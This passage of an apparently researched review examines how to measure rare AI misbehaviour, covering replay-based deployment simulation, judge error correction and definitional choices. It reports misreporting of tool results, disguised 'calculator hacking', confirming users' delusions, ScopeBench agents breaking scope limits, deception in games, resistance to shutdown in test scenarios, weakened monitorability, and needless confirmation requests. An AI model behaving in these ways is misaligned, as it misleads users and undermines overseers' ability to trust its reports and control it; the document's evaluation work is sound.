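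| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

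The method did best in the first row, where false claims about tools tripled and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. It did worst in the last row, on calculator hacking, which means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. This behaviour was 21 times as common as forecast, while the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. It accounts for most of the gap by which the simulation trails the old rates in the overall score, though the old rates would still be slightly ahead if it were excluded.

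Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer than the old rates for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer for only three of the nine that changed less. But this split depends on the outcome, so the old rates are bound to be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. A developer about to release a model doesn't know which group a behaviour will fall into.

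I think the better argument for the simulation is that it sometimes predicts a change, which the old rates can never do.

OpenAI admits that occasional large errors weaken even this use, because a developer who sees a sharp rise in a forecast can't easily tell whether the model or the simulation caused it.

Some of the forecasts were made after GPT-5.4 was released. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, but it was not significantly better at the 5% level than either the old rates (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later found and corrected two mistakes that had both favoured the simulation. The final comparison with Challenging Prompts gives p = 0.047, which they say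 should not count as confirmatory.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because the new model's users bring different conversations. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let A be the actual rate, B the rate from this replay, and F the original forecast from GPT-5.2's prefixes. Then

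F / A = (B / A) × (F / B)

B/A compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, so any gap comes from the environment. F/B keeps the model and environment fixed and changes only the prefixes. The two errors can partly cancel if they point in opposite directions.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. They suspect this happened because they generated replies through different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed.

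This is encouraging, since engineers can improve a simulation but can't obtain next month's conversations. However, the prefixes came from models released about three months apart, and the product around them was much the same. Williams and colleagues warn against applying the result to larger jumps in capability. They also found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that. They now think using only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

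### Replaying the work of agents

Recreating the environment is much harder for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would risk causing the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tool results. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. GPT-5.4 could see the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past tool calls with their results. It also had read-only access to some network services. If the new agent issued the same command as the original one, it could get the same result, including any failure. This matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

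To check realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, where guessing would give 50%. This only shows that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the difference. A more relevant check is whether the simulation reproduces known rates. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the misbehaviour rates matched "just about, within error bars", in OpenAI's words. The original transcript becomes less useful when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, so the simulation is probably least realistic for the models that differ most from their predecessors.

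### A public substitute for private conversations

Only the developer can replay its users' private conversations. To test whether outsiders could use public ones instead, Williams and colleagues turned to WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to publication. The researchers regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

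*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though the original conversations could not have contained anything like it. But the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider who measured 10 cases per 100,000 could say only that the real rate was probably between 1 and 110 per 100,000.

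Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for six behaviours they associate with agents. They report a 37-fold difference, but this is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for a group of eight behaviours that includes those six, so the exact size is unclear. The six include lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, which are among the behaviours that outside evaluators most want to measure. About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

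Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for the eight behaviours only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether it saw anything misaligned in each reply. For the 11 models with published Petri scores, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This is remarkable because the WildChat prompts come from everyday chats, while Petri tries to provoke serious misconduct. The agreement may mean that everyday faults predict serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll more cautiously suggest that ordinary faults, such as making things up, also account for much of Petri's overall score. They don't know which explanation is right.

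### The same judge on both sides

When a forecast matches the outcome, it is tempting to conclude that the rate is correct. But the same judge produced both numbers. If s is the judge's sensitivity, c its specificity and r the prevalence, the share of replies it flags is

m = s·r + (1 − c)(1 − r)

Deployment simulation forecasts the measured rate, m, and the check after release measures m again. Suppose a judge flags replies at random, at a rate of 200 per 100,000. The forecast and the outcome will both be about 200 per 100,000, and the error will be close to its perfect value of 1, even though the judge's flags carry no information about the behaviour. Agreement therefore validates the forecast of m but doesn't test whether the judge is accurate.

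OpenAI's judges are surely better than random. A judge that flagged replies at random would give every model the same rate, but the flagged rate for lying about tools rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The replies must have changed, though the change could be a habit of phrasing that the judge wrongly flags as lying. A low rate doesn't show that a judge is accurate either. A judge that flags 35.2 replies in 100,000 can't be raising many false alarms, but all of its flags could be false, or it could be missing ten real cases for each one it catches.

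Williams and colleagues reused judges that OpenAI had already validated for its safety reports, so trusting these rates means trusting that earlier work. They also note that detecting deception often depends on a model's written reasoning revealing its intent. For instance, they count a fact as fabricated only if the model indicates in its reasoning that it isn't true. If a later model stopped writing such things down, the flagged rate would fall in both the simulation and live traffic, and the two would still agree. This is a practical concern because OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, roughly how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

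### Checking a judge on live traffic

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often disempowerment occurred in about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, and checked their judge against human labels. Disempowerment includes cases where an assistant leads people to false beliefs or takes over decisions that should reflect their own values. The most common severe form, which they call reality distortion potential, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It covers replies that confirm a user's delusions, such as a belief that the government is following them. They call it "potential" because a transcript rarely shows whether the user came to believe the reply.

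A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out irrelevant conversations, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 other conversations on the same scales. Opus 4.5 matched 74% of the 350 human labels exactly and came within one level on 96%.

The second figure offers limited reassurance, because a judge that rated every moderate case as severe would always be within one level but could greatly inflate the severe rate. Fifty conversations are also far too few to test a rate this low. If the judge wrongly rated one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%, whereas sampling error is only about 0.004 percentage points either way.

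The process probably also misses some cases. In a separate check, the screening step discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full process would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. That check used conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, which may differ from ordinary ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as high-precision estimates, and the evidence supports calling the behaviour "rare, but not vanishingly so" better than it supports a rate of 0.076%.

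In live traffic, the rate of a behaviour also depends on how people use the model. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software, so the overall rate depends heavily on what people talk about. Disempowerment potential at these levels became more common in the thumbs data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine whether the models, the users, or the mix of users giving ratings had changed. Replaying the same prefixes with an older and a newer model could help determine whether the models had changed.

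### What users' reactions add

Users' reactions can also help show whether a judge is right. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses language models to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and to assess whether ChatGPT caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

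Users sometimes know things that no reader of the reply could. One user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the request didn't make clear whether to delete some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT didn't ask which the user meant or suggest a backup. It supplied code that deleted whole rows, and the user later reported that all their data was gone. A judge that saw only the reply might well have passed it. Another user had waited for hours because ChatGPT kept promising to do work in the background, which it couldn't do.

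This signal is only partly independent of language models, because they also decided which conversations contained violations, and a judge may be more likely to find fault when a complaint is visible. Sheahan also compared the judges with human experts on a separate set of conversations that deliberately over-represented problem cases. More capable judges agreed better with the experts about how serious a problem was, and they found more of the real problems without raising more false alarms.

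User reactions are least useful for measuring misbehaviour that people like. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Someone whose grand theory the model has just enthusiastically agreed with has no reason to complain, so a low complaint rate would be poor evidence that a model doesn't flatter its users. Reactions also can't improve a forecast made before release, because no user has seen the regenerated replies.

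### Situations that users have not yet created

Evaluators who prefer stress tests reply that a replay can only contain situations that have already happened. When a company gives a model new tools or more freedom to act, people bring it tasks that no earlier conversation resembles, and a new kind of misbehaviour may first appear in those tasks. A larger sample of old conversations still wouldn't include them.

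OpenAI largely agrees. It presents deployment simulation as a complement to adversarial testing, which it considers better for severe but uncommon risks, and says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. There is also little evidence so far for the audit for new behaviours. Williams and colleagues say it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but they ran the audit retrospectively, and the behaviour was fairly common. It is also the only new behaviour they know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

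Supporters of replay can answer that most harm to users comes from situations that do occur, and that invented ones are easier to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classed almost every transcript from traditional tests as a test, but only about 5% of replayed or real conversations. However, a replay of ordinary chats would probably put the rate of resisting shutdown near zero for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, even though their rates were far apart in Bloom's scenarios. A company planning to let one of these models run its servers would learn about that difference only from the invented scenarios.

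## The case for correcting the judge with some human labels

Whether evaluators invent scenarios or replay real conversations, the rates they measure include the judge's mistakes. Supporters of statistical correction point out that epidemiologists have dealt with the same problem for decades. To measure how common a disease is, epidemiologists often use a cheap test that is sometimes wrong. They try the test on people whose condition they have established more reliably, see how often it errs, and use those error rates to work out the prevalence from the share of positive results. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for this in 1978, and it also works for a judge.

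Correcting the judge with human labels lets an evaluator use a judge that isn't very accurate, as long as the evaluator knows how often it errs. The evaluator estimates this from a calibration set, which is a set of transcripts that have both a judge's verdict and a reference label. Supporters hope that a few hundred transcripts will be enough. The corrected rate then has a margin of error that accounts for both the judge's mistakes and chance in the choice of transcripts.

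### From the flagged rate to the true rate

With prevalence r, sensitivity s and specificity c as before, the flagged share is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

m = r·s + (1 − r)(1 − c)

Solving for r gives Rogan and Gladen's formula:

r = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

The numerator is the flagged rate minus the judge's false positive rate, which is how often it flags transcripts without the behaviour. The denominator is Youden's J, which is how often the judge flags transcripts with the behaviour, minus the same false positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags carry no information.

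Suppose a judge flags 5% of transcripts and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The corrected rate is

(0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87 ≈ 2.3%

If the specificity is 95% instead, the numerator is zero, and so is the corrected rate. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of transcripts that don't contain the behaviour would flag 5% of all transcripts even if the model never showed it. At a specificity of 94%, the formula gives −1.2%, which evaluators normally report as zero.

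Specificity matters even more when the behaviour is rare. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, then 100 out of 100,000 transcripts show the behaviour. The judge flags 90 of them, but it also flags 999 of the other 99,900. The flagged rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of the flags are false positives. Raising sensitivity to 100% would add only 10 flags, while raising specificity to 99.9% would remove about 900.

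*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles the judge's errors when estimating the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. A language model labels a sample of posts every day, and the team adjusts the model's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms. The team normally reports the uncorrected rate, but switches to Rogan and Gladen's formula once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

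### A corrected rate for rule-breaking agents

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), from the security company dreadnode, is one of the few applications of this method to misbehaviour by AI models. It gave eight models 30 hacking tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking the stated limits of the job. In one task, the agent has to find a code in a restricted helpdesk ticket, and the only way to read the ticket is to reassign it, which the client has forbidden. An agent that hands in the code has certainly broken the rules. Agents completed the task in 227 of 1,440 transcripts. An agent can also break the rules and still fail, so a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read the other 1,213 transcripts and flagged 331.

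To measure the judge's errors, an expert read 50 transcripts that the judge had flagged and 50 that it hadn't, without knowing which were which. The expert found violations in 36 of the flagged transcripts and in none of the others. Weighting these results by the numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90.5%. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated violation rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 30.0% to 22.6%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 37%.

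For another model, Trinity, the rate fell from 13.3% to 4.4%, which includes only the proven violations. The judge flagged 9.3% of Trinity's remaining transcripts, slightly less than the 9.5% expected from false alarms alone, so the formula counted all 16 flags as false alarms. This is right only if the judge errs as often on Trinity's transcripts as on the other models'.

The results also depend on which calibration set the evaluator uses. Five people had labelled an earlier set of 100 transcripts, on which the judge's specificity was 65.4%. With that figure, the formula would estimate that six of the eight models had no violations beyond the proven ones. This is certainly wrong for Opus 4.8, because in six of its flagged transcripts the agent had obtained the secret code but not handed it in. Eight of the judge's nine false alarms in the earlier set were on transcripts that one or two of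 the five people also considered violations, so the low specificity mostly reflects borderline cases.

The sensitivity of 100% is also uncertain. Finding no violations in 50 unflagged transcripts is compatible with a true share of up to about 6%. At 6%, the judge would have missed around 50 violations among the 882 unflagged transcripts, and its sensitivity would be nearer 82%. Caldwell and colleagues present the uncorrected rates as their main result and the corrected ones as a sensitivity analysis, which seems right because the correction depends so heavily on 100 labels.

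### How uncertain a corrected rate is

An ordinary margin of error takes the judge's verdicts as true and allows only for chance in which transcripts it read. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add the uncertainty about the judge. If the judge reads n transcripts, and the calibration set has n₁ transcripts with the behaviour and n₀ without it, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

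[ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − r)² · c(1 − c)/n₀ + r² · s(1 − s)/n₁ ] / J²

More judging reduces only the first term, so even a million verdicts can't make up for a small calibration set. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 5% of transcripts and the corrected rate was 2.3%. If the judge read 10,000 transcripts and the calibration set has 100 with the behaviour and 100 without it, the margin is ±3.8 percentage points, so the true rate could be anything from zero to 6%. About 98% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. With 1,000 calibration transcripts without the behaviour instead of 100, the margin shrinks to ±1.3 points.

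The J² appears because the formula divides by J. A one-point error in the numerator becomes a two-point error in the rate if J is 0.5, and a five-point error if J is 0.2. Variance is an average of squared errors, so it grows by factors of 4 and 25.

Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the labelling between transcripts with the behaviour and those without it. For the judge in this example, the rule gives about ten transcripts without the behaviour for each one with it, which is convenient because transcripts without it are easy to find. In their simulations, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The uncorrected intervals almost never contained it, except at a few particular true rates.

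Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats this as a hypothesis test. The test assumes the rate is at or above the limit unless a small set of human labels and a larger set of judge verdicts show otherwise.

People who can label a calibration set could instead skip the judge and estimate the rate directly from those labels. Lee and colleagues compare these two uses of the same labels, assuming the judge can label unlimited outputs for free. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 1%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 99% for the corrected judge to be more precise. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human votes between chatbot answers, and none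 was good enough to beat human labels alone, although one judge was good enough on an easier set.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found much the same on multiple-choice questions. They had eight models judge one another's answers, in 56 pairs, and calibrating the judge saved human labels in only six. On questions with images it saved none. Even these figures are optimistic, because they leave out the effort of finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate on. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. A judge can score well on GPT-5.5's answers by accepting nearly all of them, because GPT-5.5 is usually right.

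### Starting from the human labels

Rogan and Gladen's formula uses human labels only to learn about the judge. If people labelled a random sample, though, their labels are also direct evidence of the rate. Prediction-powered inference starts from that evidence and uses the judge to adjust it:

r = h + (m − m′)

Here h is the share of labelled transcripts in which people found the behaviour, m′ is the share of those transcripts that the judge flags, and m is the share it flags in the large unlabelled set. If the judge flags a larger share of the labelled sample than of the unlabelled set, the labelled sample probably contains too many real cases as well, so the correction lowers the estimate.

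Suppose the judge flags 5.0% of 10,000 transcripts, and people label another 500 chosen at random. The judge flags 28 of the 500, or 5.6%. People find the behaviour in 13 of the 500, or 2.6%, and the judge flagged 12 of those 13. The corrected estimate is 2.6% + (5.0% − 5.6%) = 2.0%.

This adjustment is too large because only 12 of the 28 flags were correct, so each extra flag represents, on average, less than half a real case. PPI++, a tuned version of the method, multiplies the adjustment by a factor λ chosen to minimise the variance. Here λ is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 2.4%. The table compares the methods on this invented example, with approximate 95% margins.

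| Method | Estimated rate | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 5.0% | ±0.4 |
| Human labels alone | 2.6% | ±1.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.9% | ±1.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.0% | ±1.7 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 2.4% | ±1.1 |

The uncorrected judge gives the narrowest margin of error but the least accurate estimate. Rogan–Gladen and the untuned method are both less precise than the human labels alone. The tuned version is more precise than those labels, and about as precise as nearly 800 human labels would be without the judge.

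The ordering of the three corrected methods holds generally for large random samples. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that even untuned prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that for yes-or-no verdicts the tuned version has the lowest variance possible. They also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using about 40 to 50 labels for each pair. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the tuned version and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be much use.

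But these results require the labelled transcripts to be a random sample of the ones whose rate the evaluator wants. When a behaviour is rare, evaluators often add cases they found by hand, until perhaps half the calibration set shows it. The human rate h is then 50% because of how the set was built, and nearly all the judge's flags in the set are correct, which is not true outside it. Lee and colleagues show that this biases prediction-powered inference but not Rogan–Gladen, which measures sensitivity only on transcripts that show the behaviour and specificity only on those that don't. Rogan–Gladen still needs the added cases to be as hard for the judge as ordinary ones, which is doubtful because the cases people find by hand are likely to be the obvious ones.

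When labels are few, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, suggest considering only judge error rates within a plausible range. The range is calculated from the human labels and keeps a few odd labels from pushing the estimate towards an implausible judge. Within that range, the method finds the failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together best fit the human labels and the judge's verdicts. In tests on a classifier of toxic comments and on unsafe replies from the model Alpaca-7B, its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of methods such as PPI++. A version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced the error by up to about 30%.

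Since mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to about 40% more. But the method introduces some bias if the true error rates lie outside the range. In a simplified version of the method, Shen and colleagues show that this bias doesn't go away with more data, and that for rare failures it comes mostly from the false-alarm rate. At a failure rate of 1%, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate causes 99 times as much bias as the same error in sensitivity.

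### Choosing which transcripts people read

Evaluators can label a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the rest without biasing the estimated rate, as long as they choose transcripts at random and know each one's chance of selection. Suppose the judge flags 500 of 10,000 transcripts, and people read 250 of the flagged ones (one in 2) and 250 of the rest (one in 38). Each case of the behaviour they find among the flagged transcripts then counts as 2, and each case among the rest counts as 38. If they find 105 cases among the flagged transcripts and 1 among the rest, the estimated rate is (105 × 2 + 1 × 38) / 10,000, or about 2.5%.

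The margin is roughly ±0.8 points, compared with ±1.1 for the tuned method on 500 transcripts sampled with equal probability. Most of the uncertainty comes from cases the judge missed. The sample contained one such case among the unflagged transcripts. Without it, the estimate would have been 2.1%, and with one more it would have been 2.9%.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, combine such audits with predictions. A statistical model uses the judge's verdict and features such as the transcript's length to give each transcript i a probability gᵢ of showing the behaviour. Human labels then correct the predictions:

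r = (1/n) Σ [ gᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − gᵢ) ]

Rᵢ is 1 if a person reads transcript i and 0 otherwise, πᵢ is the chance of selecting it, and yᵢ is the human label. The correction exactly cancels any error in the prediction gᵢ when averaged over all possible random selections. Poor predictions therefore widen the margin of error but don't bias the estimate. This holds because the selection is random and under the evaluator's control, and it requires no assumption about the judge's errors. Every transcript must have some chance of selection, including those the judge scores as clearly free of the behaviour.

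In a partly simulated test of this method with four agents, the agents' average estimated success rates were off by less than 0.3 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time. Ameur and colleagues also tested checking the interval after every transcript, as people might do if they want to stop once the answer looks clear. An ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of simulated runs, while a wider interval designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%.

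Pinterest has sampled posts at random every day for over a year. Dobi and colleagues set each post's probability of selection using its view count and a risk score from another model, then divide by that probability when they calculate the rate. A bad risk score makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. However, the weighting only corrects for how posts are chosen, not for mistakes made by the language model that does most of the labelling.

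### Where the correction runs out

Rogan and Gladen's formula can't correct a judge that never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The automatic pass/fail check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When m = 0, the formula's numerator is c − 1, which can't be positive, so the corrected rate is zero or less whatever the sensitivity. If a check truly never flags anything, J is also zero and the formula is undefined. Prediction-powered inference would still give an estimate, but its adjustment would be zero, so the estimate would just be the human rate.

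The judge's notes had often recorded the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but the final check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so the notes had no effect. The judge could also score only three qualities, and it put 113 of its 114 notes about orders and shopping carts under "brand voice". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scoring categories and the missing connection between the notes and the final check caused most of the failure. An evaluator who had started with a statistical correction would have missed a problem that better software could probably fix.

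A shortage of positive examples is harder to fix. With 30 real cases in a calibration set, an evaluator can estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 11 points either way. A random sample would need around 3,000 transcripts to contain 30 cases of a behaviour with a prevalence of 1%, and 30,000 at 0.1%. At GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking, it would need about 85,000, which would take one person more than three years to read full-time at five minutes each. Checking the transcripts the judge flags takes much less work, since reading 100 of them gives a fairly good estimate of the share flagged correctly. But that doesn't show how many cases the judge missed. Methods that estimate a judge's errors without any labels need strong assumptions.

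All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. In the coffee study, two people independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including eight that both identified. The defect rate was therefore 19% or 11% depending on whose labels were used, and none of these corrections can determine which is right.

Most of the methods have also had little testing on misbehaviour. Lee, Chen and their colleagues tested theirs on which of two answers people preferred, Choi and colleagues on multiple-choice questions, and Ameur and colleagues on whether agents completed tasks. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, found that combining all available judges, including weak ones, gives better-calibrated probabilities than keeping only the most accurate, but that test also used labelled pairs of answers. The unsafe replies in Shen and colleagues' test and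 the rule-breaking in ScopeBench are closer to what safety evaluators measure, but the violation rates were mostly well above 10%. If a behaviour occurs once in a thousand transcripts, a random sample of 500 human-labelled transcripts would most likely contain no example of it.

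## The case that a rate describes the test as much as the model

Correcting a judge requires reference labels, and the two people who read the coffee agent's conversations disagreed about which ones contained defects. Collecting more labels wouldn't help if the two readers had different ideas of what a defect is. Some researchers therefore argue that evaluators must define the behaviour before they can check whether a judge detects it correctly. Other reasonable definitions would give other rates, so on this view a rate describes the test as much as the model.

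The argument comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured things that nobody can observe directly. A political scientist who counts every country with competitive elections as a democracy will find more democracies than one who also requires a free press, and neither is wrong. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI poses the same kind of problem.

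### From a broad concept to a number

Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It starts with a broad concept, which includes everything people might mean by a word. For deception, that could include outright lies, true but misleading statements, silence about something important, false claims to have finished a task, and bluffs in a card game. The researcher narrows this to a precise definition that states which observable things count. The researcher then needs an instrument to produce verdicts, such as a judge with its instructions and a rule for combining its scores. Applying the instrument to transcripts produces the measurements.

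In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) add that the population and the target quantity need to be defined equally carefully. The share of replies that deceive, the share of conversations with at least one deceptive reply, and the share of users who are ever deceived are different quantities. A model could deceive in a small share of its replies and still deceive a large share of its users at least once.

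*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the definition of a behaviour can matter. Four AI agents played a game with four rooms, three containing food and one "death room" that costs points. Only one agent knows which is the death room. Agents score most by having a food room to themselves, so the informed agent may gain by keeping quiet. Casey and colleagues call the informed agent deceptive if it neither shares what it knows nor uses it to help the others. By that definition, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 each deceived in all 49 of their games as the informed agent.

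The two models behaved differently, though. Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its games. In 69% of its games, Grok 4.6 stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put another agent in the death room. If the definition excluded silence and endorsement, Grok 4.6's rate would drop to 31%, while Opus 5's would still be at least 90%. Casey and colleagues report each category separately, so readers can work this out.

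The population of test questions can matter just as much. *Confidently Deceptive* reports results for one model, Qwen3-32B, on three sets of questions, with the same judge and no instruction to say anything false. The judge found deception in 0% of responses to the first set, which consists of ethical dilemmas, and in 47% and 27% of responses to the other two, which put the model under pressure or give it conflicting motives. Benchmarks also differ in which kinds of deception they can detect. According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), most test whether a model makes things up and far fewer test whether it leaves things out, so a low score may reveal little about misleading omissions.

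Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the broad concept to the instrument, so the definition exists only in the judge's instructions or the labellers' heads. In two popular benchmarks for stereotyping, labellers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Writing the definition down separately lets people who know nothing about language models object to it. It also allows checks beyond comparing verdicts with labels. For example, a measure of deception should not simply track how often a model is wrong, and it should probably predict which users later complain that the model misled them.

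### One audit with its choices changed

Microsoft researchers have tested how much such choices change a rate. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that resembles Bloom but records the definition, the scenario design and the instrument in a written specification. In the first step, a language model drafts the definition and lists the alternatives it discarded, and researchers then edit the draft. This method comes from *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

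The table shows the definition of deception that Fogliato and colleagues chose for their audit. They rejected a definition limited to deliberate lies, because a transcript doesn't reveal intent, and one limited to false statements about the outside world, because it would miss omissions and invented sources.

| Step | Choice in the deception audit |
|---|---|
| Broad concept | Deception by a general-purpose chatbot |
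| Precise definition | Misrepresentation, deliberate or not, that would matter to the user, measured against facts supplied for scoring |
| Instrument | A simulated user, a judge and ten scoring criteria |
| Population | The conversations that 120 generated scenarios produce |
| Target quantity | The expected share of conversations with no violation |

The ten criteria list six things the target model must not do, such as inventing evidence, and four it must do when the situation calls for them, such as admitting uncertainty. The researchers combined the six forbidden behaviours with four kinds of situation, such as the user stating something false, and had Grok 4.3 write five scenarios for each of the 24 combinations. Grok 4.3 then played the user for up to six turns. GPT-5.5 was both the target model and the judge. A transcript was compliant only if it passed every criterion that applied.

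At baseline, 82% of the 120 transcripts were compliant. When the GPT-5.5 judge scored the same transcripts five more times, the rate stayed between 81% and 83%. Three reruns with new conversations gave rates of 82% to 87%, a range Fogliato and colleagues treat as the noise in an unchanged test. They then changed one part of the test at a time.

| What changed | Compliance rate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
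| Nothing (three reruns) | 82% to 87% |
| The judge | 80% with Claude Opus 4.7, 95% with Grok 4.3 |
| The simulated user, from Grok 4.3 to GPT-5.5 | above 90% |
| The evidence the judge needs to flag a violation | about 80% if any plausible evidence is enough, above 90% if it must be unambiguous |

The change of judge is the most striking result because the transcripts were identical, so the target model's behaviour can't explain any of the 15-point difference. An ordinary 90% interval around the baseline, about 75% to 87%, excludes the 95% from Grok 4.3. The result for the simulated user is harder to interpret because GPT-5.5 may have behaved better with the new user, or that user may have given it fewer opportunities to deceive.

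Fogliato and colleagues also found rates from 77% to 87% across the four kinds of situation. There were about 30 transcripts of each kind, so the highest and lowest rates differ by only three transcripts, which could easily be chance.

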